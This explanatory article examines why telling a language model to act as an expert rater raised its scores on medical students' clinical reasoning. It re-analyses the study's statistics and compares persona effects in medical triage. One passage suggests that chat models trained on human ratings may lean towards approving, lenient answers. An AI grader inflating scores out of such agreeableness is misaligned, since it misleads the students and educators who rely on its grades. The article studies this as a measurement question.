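# Why telling a language model to act as an expert rater can raise its scores and lower its agreement with human raters

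## How a language model grades and how its agreement with people is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now grade essays, exam answers and other models' output, and users often tell them to act as an expert. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave that instruction to two models scoring medical students' clinical reasoning. They reported in *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* that the scores rose and agreement with human experts got worse.

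An LLM rater is a language model prompted to score a piece of work. Researchers usually call it an LLM judge when the work is another model's output. A persona prompt gives the model a role, such as "act as a rater with medical expertise". The baseline prompt has the same task and criteria but no role. The persona effect is any change in the scores, or in their agreement with people, when the persona prompt replaces the baseline prompt.

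### From prompt to score

A grading prompt needs a task, criteria, a scale and the work itself. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* gives them in this order: an instruction, the criteria, a rubric that describes each score level, and slots for the text being evaluated. Worked examples and step-by-step directions are optional. Jung and colleagues' simpler baseline prompt lists eight criteria (one is whether the student asks questions in a logical sequence), sets a scale from 1, "does not meet the criterion", to 5, "fully meets the criterion", and requires a two-sentence explanation. The labels don't specify how good a student's questions must be to earn a 4 instead of a 3.

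A role adds a sentence or two to the grading prompt and in principle leaves the task unchanged. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how rewording affects LLM judges, relies on that assumption. It compares groups of five prompts that share one scoring task, and it counts swapping "expert evaluator" for "judge" as a paraphrase.

A language model writes its score as text, which it produces one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the grade is usually either the most likely score token or one that the software draws at random using those probabilities. Suppose that for one student on one criterion, the model gives a 2 a probability of 0.1, a 3 a probability of 0.3 and a 4 a probability of 0.6. The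 most likely score is then 4, while the average over many random draws is 3.5.

The temperature setting, T, controls the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the probabilities in the example become about 0.02, 0.20 and 0.78, and the average rises to 3.76. Near T = 0 the model returns 4 every time. Temperature therefore mainly changes how much repeated scores scatter, but it also moves the average when the probabilities are lopsided.

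The prompt's wording changes the probabilities themselves, before a score is chosen from them. If an added sentence shifts 0.2 of the probability from 3 to 4, the average at T = 1 rises from 3.5 to 3.7 while the most likely score stays at 4. Someone sampling at a high temperature would therefore see a persona effect that someone always taking the top token would miss. Wording can also have much larger effects. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of computer-science exams, a short "strict grader" preamble raised the average error of 14 of 17 open-weights models to 8 points or more out of 35.

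Some researchers use the whole distribution of scores instead of drawing a single number from it. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that scores computed from the distribution usually did better than the single decoded score. But the gain depends on how the model reaches its grade. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that when models write out their reasoning first, the distribution is often much more concentrated, so its average is close to the most likely score. Most of the randomness then comes from the sampled reasoning.

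Raising the temperature makes a judge's repeated scores vary more, but it seems to have little effect on how well their average ranks responses or on agreement with people. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) ran a judge five times on each of 30 responses at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. The typical standard deviation of the repeated scores grew from 0.07 to 0.59 to 1.01. Yet the average score for each response tracked the responses' true order equally well at all three settings, with a rank correlation near 0.88, partly because averaging five runs cancels much of the noise. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), agreement with people hardly changed across four temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 for the Llama and Gemini models tested, and the choice of grading scale mattered more.

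In *Rating Roulette* (2025), turning sampling off removed the variation between runs but lowered accuracy against human judgments, so it may not be the right fix. A majority vote over three sampled runs did better than a single run. When two prompts are compared on one run each, sampling noise can look like a persona effect, especially with few students.

### Why people add a role

Companies that sell language models have recommended giving them a persona. Google Cloud's grading template opens, by default, with "You are an expert evaluator", so anyone who copies it is using a persona prompt, perhaps without noticing. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide lists "Identity" as the usual first section of a developer's instructions, and one of its sample prompts begins "You are a world class web developer".

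Anthropic's *System prompts* guide, as it stood in November 2025, listed "enhanced accuracy" among the benefits of giving the model a role and said the right role could turn it into a "virtual domain expert". In the guide's main example, the model finds a software contract fairly standard when it has no role, but finds serious risks and advises against signing when it is given the role of a large company's general counsel. This example suggests that an expert role would make a grader harsher, which is the opposite of what Jung and colleagues saw.

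The advice has since become more modest. In *Prompting best practices*, its guide for current models, Anthropic recommends a role to focus behaviour and tone, and no longer promises accuracy. It had already written in *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) that heavy-handed role prompting is often unnecessary with modern models, and suggested stating the wanted perspective directly. Google Cloud describes a persona as an optional part of a prompt in *Prompt design strategies*. Google Cloud's list of best practices still included "Assign a role" in January 2026, but no longer did by June.

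An expert persona might plausibly help because a language model continues text in the way its training data make likely, and text that follows an expert's introduction tends to be better informed than text that follows a layperson's. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that personas are statistically associated with approaches more likely to produce correct answers. Lennart Meincke, a co-author, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that early on "people assumed personas would really help, but it matters less today". In grading, Jung and colleagues expected a clinical persona to capture some of the reasoning that experts use when they score, and so to bring the model's scores closer to the experts' scores.

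### Two meanings of "inflated"

A claim that a persona prompt "inflates" scores can mean that the scores are higher than the human raters' average for the same work, which is score inflation proper. It can also mean only that the scores are higher than those the same model gives without the persona, which is a persona effect and involves no comparison with human raters.

A rise in scores and score inflation can each occur without the other. Suppose the human average is 3.0. If a model averages 2.5 under the baseline prompt and 2.9 under the persona prompt, the persona has raised its scores by 0.4 and brought them closer to the human average, with no score inflation. If a model averages 3.6 under the baseline prompt and 3.4 under the persona prompt, its scores are inflated both times, but less so with the persona. A rise is certain to widen the gap only when the baseline average is already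 at or above the human average.

Assessment researchers use the older terms severity and leniency to describe a rater's general level. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, define severity as a rater's tendency to score consistently lower than other raters, and leniency as the tendency to score consistently higher. Both therefore depend on which raters are being compared. LLM raters differ from one another in severity much as people do.

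### Measuring agreement

Rank agreement is the extent to which two raters put the work in the same order. Researchers usually measure it with a correlation coefficient, either Spearman's, which uses only the ranks, or Pearson's, which uses the scores but ignores any constant difference between the raters. Absolute agreement is how close the scores themselves are, so a constant difference lowers it.

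The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement by splitting up the variation in the scores. In its two-way, single-rater, absolute-agreement form it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{students}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{students}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The numerator of the ICC is the variance from real differences between students. The denominator adds the variance from one rater being more lenient than the other and any remaining variance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. Under the usual cut-offs, which Jung and colleagues adopt, an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and anything higher is good or excellent.

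Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) starts from the squared gap between the two scores for each student, so a two-point gap costs four times as much as a one-point gap. It then corrects for chance:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap observed}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

Chance agreement is the agreement found by pairing every score from one rater with every score from the other, regardless of student. Jiao and colleagues use a common benchmark of 0.7 for acceptable agreement.

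Suppose a human rater gives four students scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order and spacing of the scores are the same, so the correlation is exactly 1.

The ICC calculation starts with the average of the two scores for each student, which gives 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The variance of these averages, using a divisor of three (one less than the number of students), is 5/3, or about 1.67. The raters' own averages are 2.5 and 3.5, with a variance of 0.5. There is no leftover error, because the raters differ by exactly one point on every student. (When there is leftover error, the two variances need a correction.) The ICC is therefore 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5 + 0), or about 0.77.

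For QWK, the human and model scores differ by one point for every student, so the average squared gap is 1. Pairing each of the four human scores with each of the four model scores gives 16 pairs whose squared gaps add up to 56, an average of 3.5. QWK is 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71.

A rater that scores every student one point too high on a five-point scale thus gets an ICC in the "good" band and a QWK above the benchmark. Checking for score inflation therefore requires comparing average scores as well. The size of the penalty also depends heavily on the students, as two variations show. In every row below, each model score is off by exactly one point.

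| Human scores | Model scores | Correlation | ICC | QWK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

In the middle row, the model's average is right, but it puts neighbouring students in the wrong order, which lowers all three measures. In the bottom row, the model is consistently one point too lenient, as in the top row, but the students are more alike. This makes the one-point error larger relative to the real variation between students, so the ICC drops from 0.77 to 0.40. An ICC from one group of students thus does not transfer to another group with a different spread of ability.

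The opposite pattern, good absolute agreement with poor rank agreement, also occurs in real data. In *DischargeBench* (2026), physicians and an LLM judge rated conversations in which a model explained hospital discharge to simulated patients. Absolute agreement was 0.87 between physicians and 0.82 between the judge and physicians, but the corresponding rank correlations were only 0.21 and 0.28. The raters agreed on the general level of the conversations but could not reliably tell better ones from worse ones.

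Results are much easier to interpret when a paper reports both correlation and absolute agreement. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.759 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.746 between GPT-5.4 and the human consensus. The two values are close, so a large constant difference between the model's scores and the human scores is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement.

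### Human raters disagree too

All these measures take human scores as the reference, but human scores contain error, and the amount varies with the task. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, medical educators graded 902 short exam answers, and every pair of graders agreed with an ICC and a QWK of 0.90 to 0.92. Essays are harder to grade consistently. Jiao and colleagues had two certified raters give overall scores to 30 students' writing in Chinese, and the raters' QWK ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 across four tasks, meeting the 0.7 benchmark on only one. For clinical reasoning, Jung and colleagues' two human raters reached an ICC of just 0.45.

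Disagreement of that size limits how closely any model can agree with the human raters. Suppose each human score is the student's true score plus independent random error, with neither human more severe than the other. An ICC of 0.45 then means that 45 per cent of the variance in a human's scores comes from differences in the students' true scores. A rater that always gave the true score would correlate with a single human at only √0.45, or about 0.67. Averaging the two humans' scores cancels some of their error and raises this maximum to about 0.79. A model with a correlation of 0.6 on such a task may be close to the best possible, but 0.6 on the short exam answers would be a clear failure.

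A model can therefore agree with a human better than another human does without being an expert. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, two human graders differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average, and the best model setup had an average error of 1.64. Choosing the best of 171 setups makes that error look somewhat smaller than it really is. If both humans share a blind spot, a model with the same blind spot will agree with them more than a model that grades the work correctly.

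## The study in which an expert prompt raised medical students' scores

Jung and colleagues, at Harvard and the University of Münster, tested whether a language model could read a medical student's conversation with a patient and judge how well the student reasoned, a job that usually takes up a senior doctor's time. They posted the paper in September 2025 and presented it that October at a conference of the National Council on Measurement in Education, a US association of testing specialists. They varied three settings, which were the expert prompt, the size of the model and the temperature. The paper's abstract singles out model size, rather than the expert prompt, as the setting that mattered most.

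### The conversations and the scale

The material was 84 written conversations, in German, between 21 students and four fictional patients. The dialogue of one was missing, which left 83.

The conversations almost certainly come from an earlier trial, reported in *Large language models improve clinical decision making of medical students* (Brügge, Ricchizzi and colleagues, 2024). In that trial, 21 Münster students questioned four simulated patients, who had a slipped disc, a stroke, meningitis and a concussion. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, played the patients, and each student had six minutes per patient to take a history and reach a suspected diagnosis. The two papers have two authors in common, the same numbers of students and patients, and the same eight grading criteria. One student's first conversation also seems to be missing from the trial, because a comparison of the two groups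 on that case has the degrees of freedom for only 20 students.

In the trial, ten of the 21 students received feedback from ChatGPT after every conversation, on the same eight criteria that the LLM raters later used, so they had practised with a language model's interpretation of the scale. Human raters who didn't know which students had received feedback scored the feedback group higher by the end (3.60 against 3.02), so the feedback probably improved the conversations in ways that people recognise too. It could still have made the conversations unusually likely to get high scores from a language model, a possibility that Jung and colleagues don't discuss.

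The scale came from two earlier studies. In *Observable phenomena that reveal medical students' clinical reasoning ability during expert assessment*, Haring, Cools and colleagues (2017) asked six expert physicians to think aloud while watching recordings of students with patients, and identified the signs of good reasoning the physicians relied on. In *Assessing clinical reasoning in undergraduate medical students during history taking*, Fürstenberg, Helm and colleagues (2020) turned eight of those signs into a scale with scores from 1 to 5. The eight signs are that the student takes the lead, recognises relevant information, specifies symptoms, asks questions that point to pathophysiological thinking (thinking about how a disease produces its symptoms), puts questions in a logical order, checks with the patient, summarises, and gathers information efficiently.

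The scale is hard to apply consistently, even for its developers. When two of them scored ten videos in a pilot, their intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.541. Fürstenberg and colleagues advised anyone using the scale to train raters first, with agreed anchors for turning observations into scores. Neither prompt in the later study contains such anchors.

### Two prompts and eight LLM raters

The baseline prompt takes its criteria and scale almost word for word from the prompt the trial used to give students feedback, but omits the request for three suggestions for improvement. Both prompts say the student is in the third semester, which was true of most but not all of the trial's participants.

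The expert prompt keeps the criteria, the scale and the required two-sentence explanation, and adds text before them. The first added sentence defines clinical decision-making as the process by which physicians gather, evaluate and interpret information to decide on a diagnosis and treatment. The prompt then assigns the model the role of a rater with medical expertise who is evaluating students for their "mastery" of clinical decision-making. The added text ends with the instruction "Provide outputs that a rater with medical expertise would create." Nothing in it describes how an expert's scores differ from anyone else's. It includes no example of a conversation that deserves a 2, no advice on how strict to be, and no guidance on what a student should ask a patient with a suspected stroke.

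Jung and colleagues gave each of the two prompts to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7. Each of the eight combinations served as a separate LLM rater and scored every student. Two human raters with medical expertise scored the same conversations.

To compare average scores, the researchers averaged each rater's scores for each student across eight items and four conversations. Each average combines 32 item scores (24 for the student with the missing conversation). Averaging hides any differences between items, and the researchers list it as a limitation because they had to assume that all eight items measure one underlying skill.

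The LLM raters were fairly consistent when they scored the students a second time. The ICC between each rater's two sets of scores was between 0.76 and 0.87, except for GPT-4o-mini with the expert prompt at the higher temperature, which had a lower ICC. GPT-4o with the baseline prompt at the lower temperature was the most consistent.

### How far the scores rose

The human raters' average was 3.19, and all eight LLM raters averaged higher. The published regression gives each LLM rater's average. It starts from a reference group (GPT-4o-mini, low temperature, baseline prompt) and adds coefficients for each change of setting and for combinations of changes. The reference group's average is 3.523. For GPT-4o at the same settings, it is 3.523 − 0.228 = 3.295. Giving GPT-4o the expert prompt adds 0.274 for the prompt and −0.142 for the combination of prompt and large model, which brings its average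 to 3.427.

The same arithmetic fills in the rest. The persona effects below come from the unrounded averages.

| LLM rater | Baseline prompt | Expert prompt | Persona effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, temperature 0.2 | 3.52 | 3.80 | +0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini, temperature 0.7 | 3.79 | 3.92 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, temperature 0.2 | 3.29 | 3.43 | +0.13 |
| GPT-4o, temperature 0.7 | 3.30 | 3.44 | +0.14 |

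Jung and colleagues report that expert prompting was associated with significantly higher scores "overall", with a coefficient of 0.27. But because their regression includes interaction terms, that coefficient is the persona effect only for the reference settings, GPT-4o-mini at low temperature. This effect is about twice as large as the effect for any other combination of model and temperature. The simple average across the four combinations is 0.17.

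An effect of 0.13 is small but not trivial. A student's average is the mean of 32 item scores, so it rises by about 0.13 if four of them go up by one point. Every LLM rater already scored above the human average with the baseline prompt, so any rise widened the gap. For GPT-4o at low temperature, the gap grew from about 0.10 to 0.24.

The choice of model affected scores more than the role did. GPT-4o-mini's four averages exceed GPT-4o's by a mean of about 0.39 points, nearly three times the typical persona effect. Switching from the small model to the large one would have removed more of the excess than the expert prompt added.

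It is less clear whether GPT-4o's scores were inflated under the baseline prompt. Its average was 0.10 above the human average, which is small next to the standard errors of the two averages (0.065 for the model and 0.054 for the humans), so chance could account for the difference. The researchers write that the reference group scored significantly above the human average, with p < .001. However, the p-value beside a regression's intercept tests whether the intercept differs from zero, which it must on a scale that starts at 1, and not whether it differs from the human average.

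### The 21 extra observations

Eight LLM raters and 21 students give 168 student averages, but the regression table lists 189 observations. The extra 21, one per student, suggest that the human raters' averaged scores entered the regression as a ninth rater.

That would be harmless if the regression had a term to separate humans from models. It doesn't seem to. Two measures of fit printed under the table, AIC and BIC, penalise the same model differently for each quantity it estimates, so the gap between them gives the number of quantities, *p*:

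$$p = \frac{\text{BIC} - \text{AIC}}{\ln(189) - 2} = \frac{166.5 - 137.3}{3.24} \approx 9$$

Eight of the nine are the printed coefficients, and the remaining one is the residual variance. That leaves no coefficient for being human.

The regression may have pooled the human scores with those of one LLM rater. Its three columns record whether a rater was a large model, ran at a high temperature and got the expert prompt. A human rater would naturally get a zero in all three, which is also the code for GPT-4o-mini at low temperature with the baseline prompt. If the human scores were coded this way, the regression's starting point was the average of the human scores and that LLM rater's scores.

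The table gives an R², the share of variation in scores that the regression explains, of 0.293, which also fits this explanation. R² calculated from the eight averages and the residual variance is 0.29 if the reference group holds 42 observations and every other group holds 21, and about 0.32 if the groups are equal in size.

If this is what happened, the printed 3.523 is halfway between the human average of 3.19 and GPT-4o-mini's true average at those settings, which must be about 3.86. The same model averaged 3.80 with the expert prompt, so the persona effect in that row would be about −0.06 instead of +0.27, the most striking number in the study. The reported effect of temperature on this model would also disappear, because 3.79 at the higher temperature would no longer be a rise.

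This is an inference from summary statistics, and only the underlying data could confirm it. But the numbers fit closely enough to make 0.27 unreliable as the size of the persona effect. The other three effects don't involve the reference group, so they hold whether or not the inference is correct. If it is correct, the expert prompt raised the average by about 0.14 in three of four comparisons and left it roughly unchanged in the fourth, for a mean of 0.09.

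### The same students in every group

The regression treats each observation as if it came from a different student, though every LLM rater scored the same 21 students. This probably makes the persona effect look less certain than it is, although ignoring repeated measurements often does the opposite.

For GPT-4o at low temperature, the persona effect was 0.13. The table's standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.10 for that effect, so a 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.33 and include zero. Most of that uncertainty comes from differences in ability between students. A paired analysis would remove this source of uncertainty by subtracting each student's baseline score from their score under the expert prompt, then averaging the 21 differences. Because the GPT-4o raters ordered and scored the students very similarly (their ICCs with one another were 0.77 to 0.91),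 pairing would cut the standard error to between 0.03 and 0.05, and an effect of 0.13 would be hard to attribute to chance.

The rise in GPT-4o's scores is therefore probably real for these students and these prompts. Anyone with the data could easily check this with the paired comparison. But the result would cover only 21 students from one medical school and four cases in neurology and neurosurgery, so it might not hold for other students or cases.

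### Whether agreement fell

Jung and colleagues report "poorer alignment with human ratings", but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the rise in scores.

They report the ICCs between humans and LLM raters as ranges. GPT-4o-mini's were all below 0.20. GPT-4o's were between 0.41 and 0.57, similar to the 0.45 between the two human raters. Each range covers both prompts and both temperatures. The coefficients for individual pairs of raters appear only in a figure, and the text doesn't report the size of the drop, a confidence interval or a test of whether the drop exceeds chance.

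If every ICC between a human and GPT-4o lies between 0.41 and 0.57, the expert prompt can't have lowered any of them by more than 0.16. For GPT-4o-mini, agreement was so poor under both prompts that it can't have fallen much.

With 21 students, differences of this size are hard to establish. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.73 for the human raters' own ICC of 0.45. Two ICCs that share the same students and the same human scores are easier to compare than that interval suggests, because much of the error is common to both. The uncertainty in their difference has to be calculated separately, for example by drawing 21 students at random with replacement, computing the ICC under each prompt, recording the difference, and repeating this a few thousand times. The spread of the differences shows how much of the drop could be due to which students happened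 to take part.

Even a real drop might not be a separate finding, because higher scores alone can lower absolute agreement. For two raters, the ICC is approximately

$$\text{ICC} \approx \frac{2\,\text{cov}}{\text{var}_{\text{human}} + \text{var}_{\text{model}} + \text{gap}^2}$$

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two raters' scores go up and down together, and gap is the difference between their averages. The reported standard errors imply that students' average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25 from the human raters and 0.30 from GPT-4o with the baseline prompt at low temperature. The variances are then about 0.061 and 0.089.

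Suppose that GPT-4o starts at the top of the reported range, with an ICC of 0.57 and a gap of 0.105. The denominator is 0.061 + 0.089 + 0.011, or 0.161. If the persona effect is added and nothing else changes, the gap becomes 0.237, its square becomes 0.056, and the denominator grows to 0.206. The ICC falls to 0.57 × 0.161 / 0.206, or about 0.44. This drop of 0.13 comes entirely from scoring everyone a little higher, and it is close to the most that the reported ranges allow.

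The students' scores are so close together that a small overall shift in the model's scores greatly reduces its agreement with human raters. The poorer alignment may therefore be a result of the higher scores rather than a separate effect. In that case, the expert prompt didn't make the model any worse at telling a strong student from a weak one, and subtracting a constant from its scores would restore the lost agreement.

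The LLM raters' agreement with one another also suggests that the expert role did not give the model a doctor's view of good reasoning. The lowest ICC between any two GPT-4o raters was 0.77, and some of those pairs had one rater with the expert prompt and one without. GPT-4o raters with different prompts thus agreed about as well as a typical LLM rater agreed with itself on a second try. A doctor's view of good reasoning would probably have changed the order of the scores more.

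Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting the absolute-agreement ICC together with the consistency ICC, which leaves out constant differences between raters. Having both would have made it easier to tell how the expert prompt changed the scores. A drop in only the absolute-agreement ICC would mean that the prompt had shifted the level of the model's scores, while a drop in both would mean that the model also ranked the students less as the doctors did.

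### How good the human reference is

All of these results use the average of two human raters as the standard, and Jung and colleagues name the small number of human raters as a major limitation. They call their ICC of 0.45 "moderate", although it is poor under the cut-offs they adopt.

The figure is also puzzling because Brügge and colleagues reported an ICC of 0.924 between two human raters on what appear to be the same conversations. They used the consistency form, saying they cared whether the raters ranked students similarly, not whether their scores matched. Liljequist and colleagues explain that a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC indicates that one rater scores systematically higher than the other.

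If that were the whole explanation, the values of 0.924 and 0.45, together with the spread of the students' averages, would imply a constant difference of about 0.37 points between the two doctors. The human average of 3.19 would then be the midpoint between a stricter doctor near 3.0 and a more lenient one near 3.4. GPT-4o would fall between the two doctors with the baseline prompt, at 3.29, and slightly above the more lenient one with the expert prompt, at 3.43. The difference between the doctors would be more than twice as large as the typical persona effect.

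Other possible explanations are that the later study used different human raters or new scores, or that the two papers calculated the ICC over different units, such as single conversations in one and student averages in the other. Because the method of calculation can change the result, Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the ICC and ask researchers to state which one they used. Jung and colleagues specify absolute agreement for the repeated scoring by LLM raters, but mention only a two-way model for the comparison with humans.

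If two experts disagree this much, then "scores like an expert" doesn't name a single target.

### The item that the models read differently

On item 4, the LLM raters agreed closely with one another but poorly with the human raters. Jung and colleagues suggest that models and people understood the criterion differently, which is plausible given its wording.

In the original scale, the item concerns questions "that point to pathophysiological thinking", but both prompts ask the model to assess something different: whether the student's questions "suggest that specific causes or circumstances lead to certain symptoms". For example, a student might ask a patient with back pain about numbness around the groin. A doctor would recognise that the student is worried about a disc pressing on the nerves, and would give credit for that reasoning. But read literally, the question doesn't suggest that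 any cause leads to any symptom, so a rater who follows the prompt's wording could fairly score it lower. That rater could also give a high score to a student who puts crude causal guesses to the patient.

Eight LLM raters can agree on such an item because they all read an ambiguous sentence the same way. The researchers conclude more generally that agreement among models is not evidence that the models agree with people.

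An expert role might also have been expected to help with item 4, since a doctor would know what the criterion is meant to assess. But the expert prompt repeats the ambiguous sentence unchanged, so the role could help only by leading the model to set the literal wording aside. Comparing the prompts on item 4 would be useful, because a role that adds medical understanding should improve agreement there first, but the paper's text doesn't give that breakdown.

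### The role and the text around it

Jung and colleagues conclude that persona prompting, "at least in this case", may not effectively replicate how human experts evaluate. They suggest adding a few worked examples to the prompt instead, recommend GPT-4o over GPT-4o-mini for this kind of formative assessment, and want people to keep checking the scores. They also warn against having models grade some students and humans grade others, since a difference in leniency would make the grades unfair.

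The study's design can't support even the modest version of the claim, which still attributes the effect to the persona. The expert prompt differs from the baseline prompt in the definition, the role and the instruction to produce what an expert would, and any of these differences could have raised the scores.

The definition describes clinical decision-making largely as gathering and interpreting information. Students taking a history gather a lot of information, so a model that has just read the definition might give them more credit for it. The instruction to write like an expert could also change the two-sentence explanation, perhaps towards the encouraging tone of a clinical teacher. The prompt doesn't specify whether the explanation or the scores come first, but if the model writes the explanation first, a kinder one could then raise the scores. Or the additional text may have shifted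 the scores whatever it said, as small changes of wording often do.

Separating these possibilities takes more prompts, each of which adds one thing to the baseline.

| Added to the baseline prompt | Likely cause if the scores rise as before |
| --- | --- |
| The definition of clinical decision-making alone | The description of the subject |
| "Act as a rater with medical expertise" alone | The expert role |
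| The order to produce an expert's outputs alone | Imitation of how experts write |
| A neutral passage of the same length | Any extra text |
| A role without expertise, such as a rater with no medical training | Any role, expert or not |

The additions might also work only in combination, so a full test would include all eight ways of combining the definition, the role and the order. It should also try several phrasings of each, because with only one phrasing we can't tell whether the expert role raises scores or whether that particular sentence does.

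The neutral passage and the role without expertise are the most informative controls. If the neutral passage also raises GPT-4o's scores by 0.14, the effect has nothing to do with expertise. If the medical role raises them and the role without expertise doesn't, the model is responding to the claim of expertise, though this wouldn't explain why that claim makes it score more generously.

None of this needs new students or new human scores. The eight combinations and two controls make ten prompts, so running them with two models on 83 conversations requires 1,660 gradings for each run at one temperature.

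## The view that the role changes how lenient the model is

If the role itself raised the scores in the medical-student study, it may have done so by making the model more lenient. On this view, GPT-4o credited the same questions and penalized the same omissions under both prompts, but required less for each score when the prompt called it an expert.

### A lower bar for every student

A model's training data include marks and comments by many kinds of rater, some lenient and some strict. A role narrows which kind the model imitates. If raters of that kind give higher marks for the same work, the model becomes more likely to give every student a higher score.

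The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying human raters, makes this idea precise. In a simplified form, it gives the odds that a rater chooses score *k* over the score just below it:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \tau_k$$

Here θ is the quality of the student's work, α is the rater's severity, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and τ is the difficulty of that step on the scale. The leniency view is that the role lowers α and does not change the other three parameters.

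If the model gives a student a 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the average score is 3.5. Lowering α by 0.5 multiplies the odds of each score against the one below by about 1.65. The probabilities become roughly 0.04, 0.22 and 0.73, and the average rises to 3.69. For a weaker student with the same initial probabilities in reverse order, the average rises from 2.5 to 2.76. The students stay in the same order, but the weaker one gains more because the stronger one was already near the top of the available scores. So even a pure change in severity doesn't add the same number of points to everyone.

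### Why an expert might be lenient

None of this explains why an expert should be more lenient rather than stricter. There are several possible reasons, all of them still hypotheses.

A model told to act as a clinical teacher might adopt the encouraging tone that such teachers may use with students, which could make its explanation kinder and so raise a score that follows it. The nearest evidence is from *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026), in which six GPT and Llama models scored student essays and explained each score. Essays with low scores got mostly criticism, and essays with high scores got mostly praise, although the pattern was weaker for some traits, such as word choice. This correlation doesn't show that praise raises scores, since a model may praise an essay because it is good, or to justify a score it was going to give anyway. Asking for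 scores without explanations would be a better test, because any persona effect that remained couldn't come from the explanation's tone.

The model may also be lenient because it tends to approve in general. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which may reward agreeable answers. But the same model would have this tendency under the baseline prompt too, so it can explain a persona effect only if the role strengthens it. The word "mastery" in Jung and colleagues' expert prompt might strengthen it by suggesting that the students have some mastery, but then the effect would come from that word rather than from the role.

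The role might also change what the model expects of a student. Someone who teaches medicine knows how little a third-semester student can do, and might give a 4 for work that would be poor from a doctor. Both prompts mention the third semester, but an expert role could lead the model to give it more weight. It is just as plausible that the role makes the model stricter, since a specialist may have forgotten what beginners find hard. When Mathew and colleagues added the student's school grade to their prompt, agreement with human raters improved modestly in some cases but not consistently, so telling a model the student's level doesn't reliably bring its standard closer to a teacher's. Replacing "third semester" with "final year" in both medical prompts would test the idea more directly, because the persona effect should change if the role works through expectations.

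These explanations are too flexible, because if the expert prompt had lowered the scores, someone could have explained that just as easily by pointing to experts' high standards. The leniency view therefore describes the form of the effect (a change in severity) better than it predicts the direction.

### Medical roles in triage

The clearest sign that a medical role can shift a model's threshold comes from triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) added one sentence naming a role, such as emergency physician or emergency nurse, to otherwise identical instructions. Five medical language models then chose whether each patient should stay at home or seek routine or emergency care. The cases were 1,466 emergency-department patients with a suspected stroke or a brief stroke-like attack, and 201 patients with routine complaints.

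The medical roles made the models choose emergency care more often. In the model that changed most, the share of patients sent to emergency care rose by 21 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points in the emergency cases and fell by about 10 in the routine ones.

A lower bar for "emergency" explains why accuracy changed differently in the two groups, because sending more people to hospital is usually right when most of them are seriously ill and usually wrong when they aren't. If the role had improved the models' medical judgement, accuracy should have risen in both groups. The models with a medical role also raised more false alarms for each dangerous case they missed than the models without a role did, which fits a lower bar.

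Abdullahi and colleagues call personas "behavioral priors". A prior is an expectation held before looking at the case. Changing a prior adds the same constant to the log-odds for every case, as does changing α in the Rasch model. The analogy is imperfect because nobody has shown that the models combine a prior with evidence in this way. The study also measured how often the answer a model wrote matched the answer it had given the highest probability. The role raised this rate by about 4 percentage points in one large model but lowered it in some smaller models, by about 20 points in the routine cases. In those smaller models, the role seems to have done more than shift one underlying set of probabilities.

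Three clinicians in the study also compared pairs of responses, one written with a medical role and one without. On questions about patient safety, they preferred the response with the medical role in 77.5 per cent of the judgements they made with at least 50 per cent confidence. On the quality of the reasoning behind triage decisions, their confidence was low for 95.9 per cent of responses. These results are consistent with the role changing how cautious a model is more than how well it reasons, but the evidence is weak because the clinicians co-wrote the paper and saw only pairs on which all three LLM judges had agreed.

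Describing the doctor's style didn't work as expected, which is harder to reconcile with the leniency view. One model sent 72 per cent of patients to emergency care when playing a "cautious" emergency physician and 69 per cent when playing a "bold" one. Another sent 85 per cent as the cautious physician and 87 per cent as the bold one. "Cautious" is ambiguous, since a cautious doctor might send more patients to hospital or might avoid drastic steps. Still, if roles move a threshold, the direction seems hard to predict from the words.

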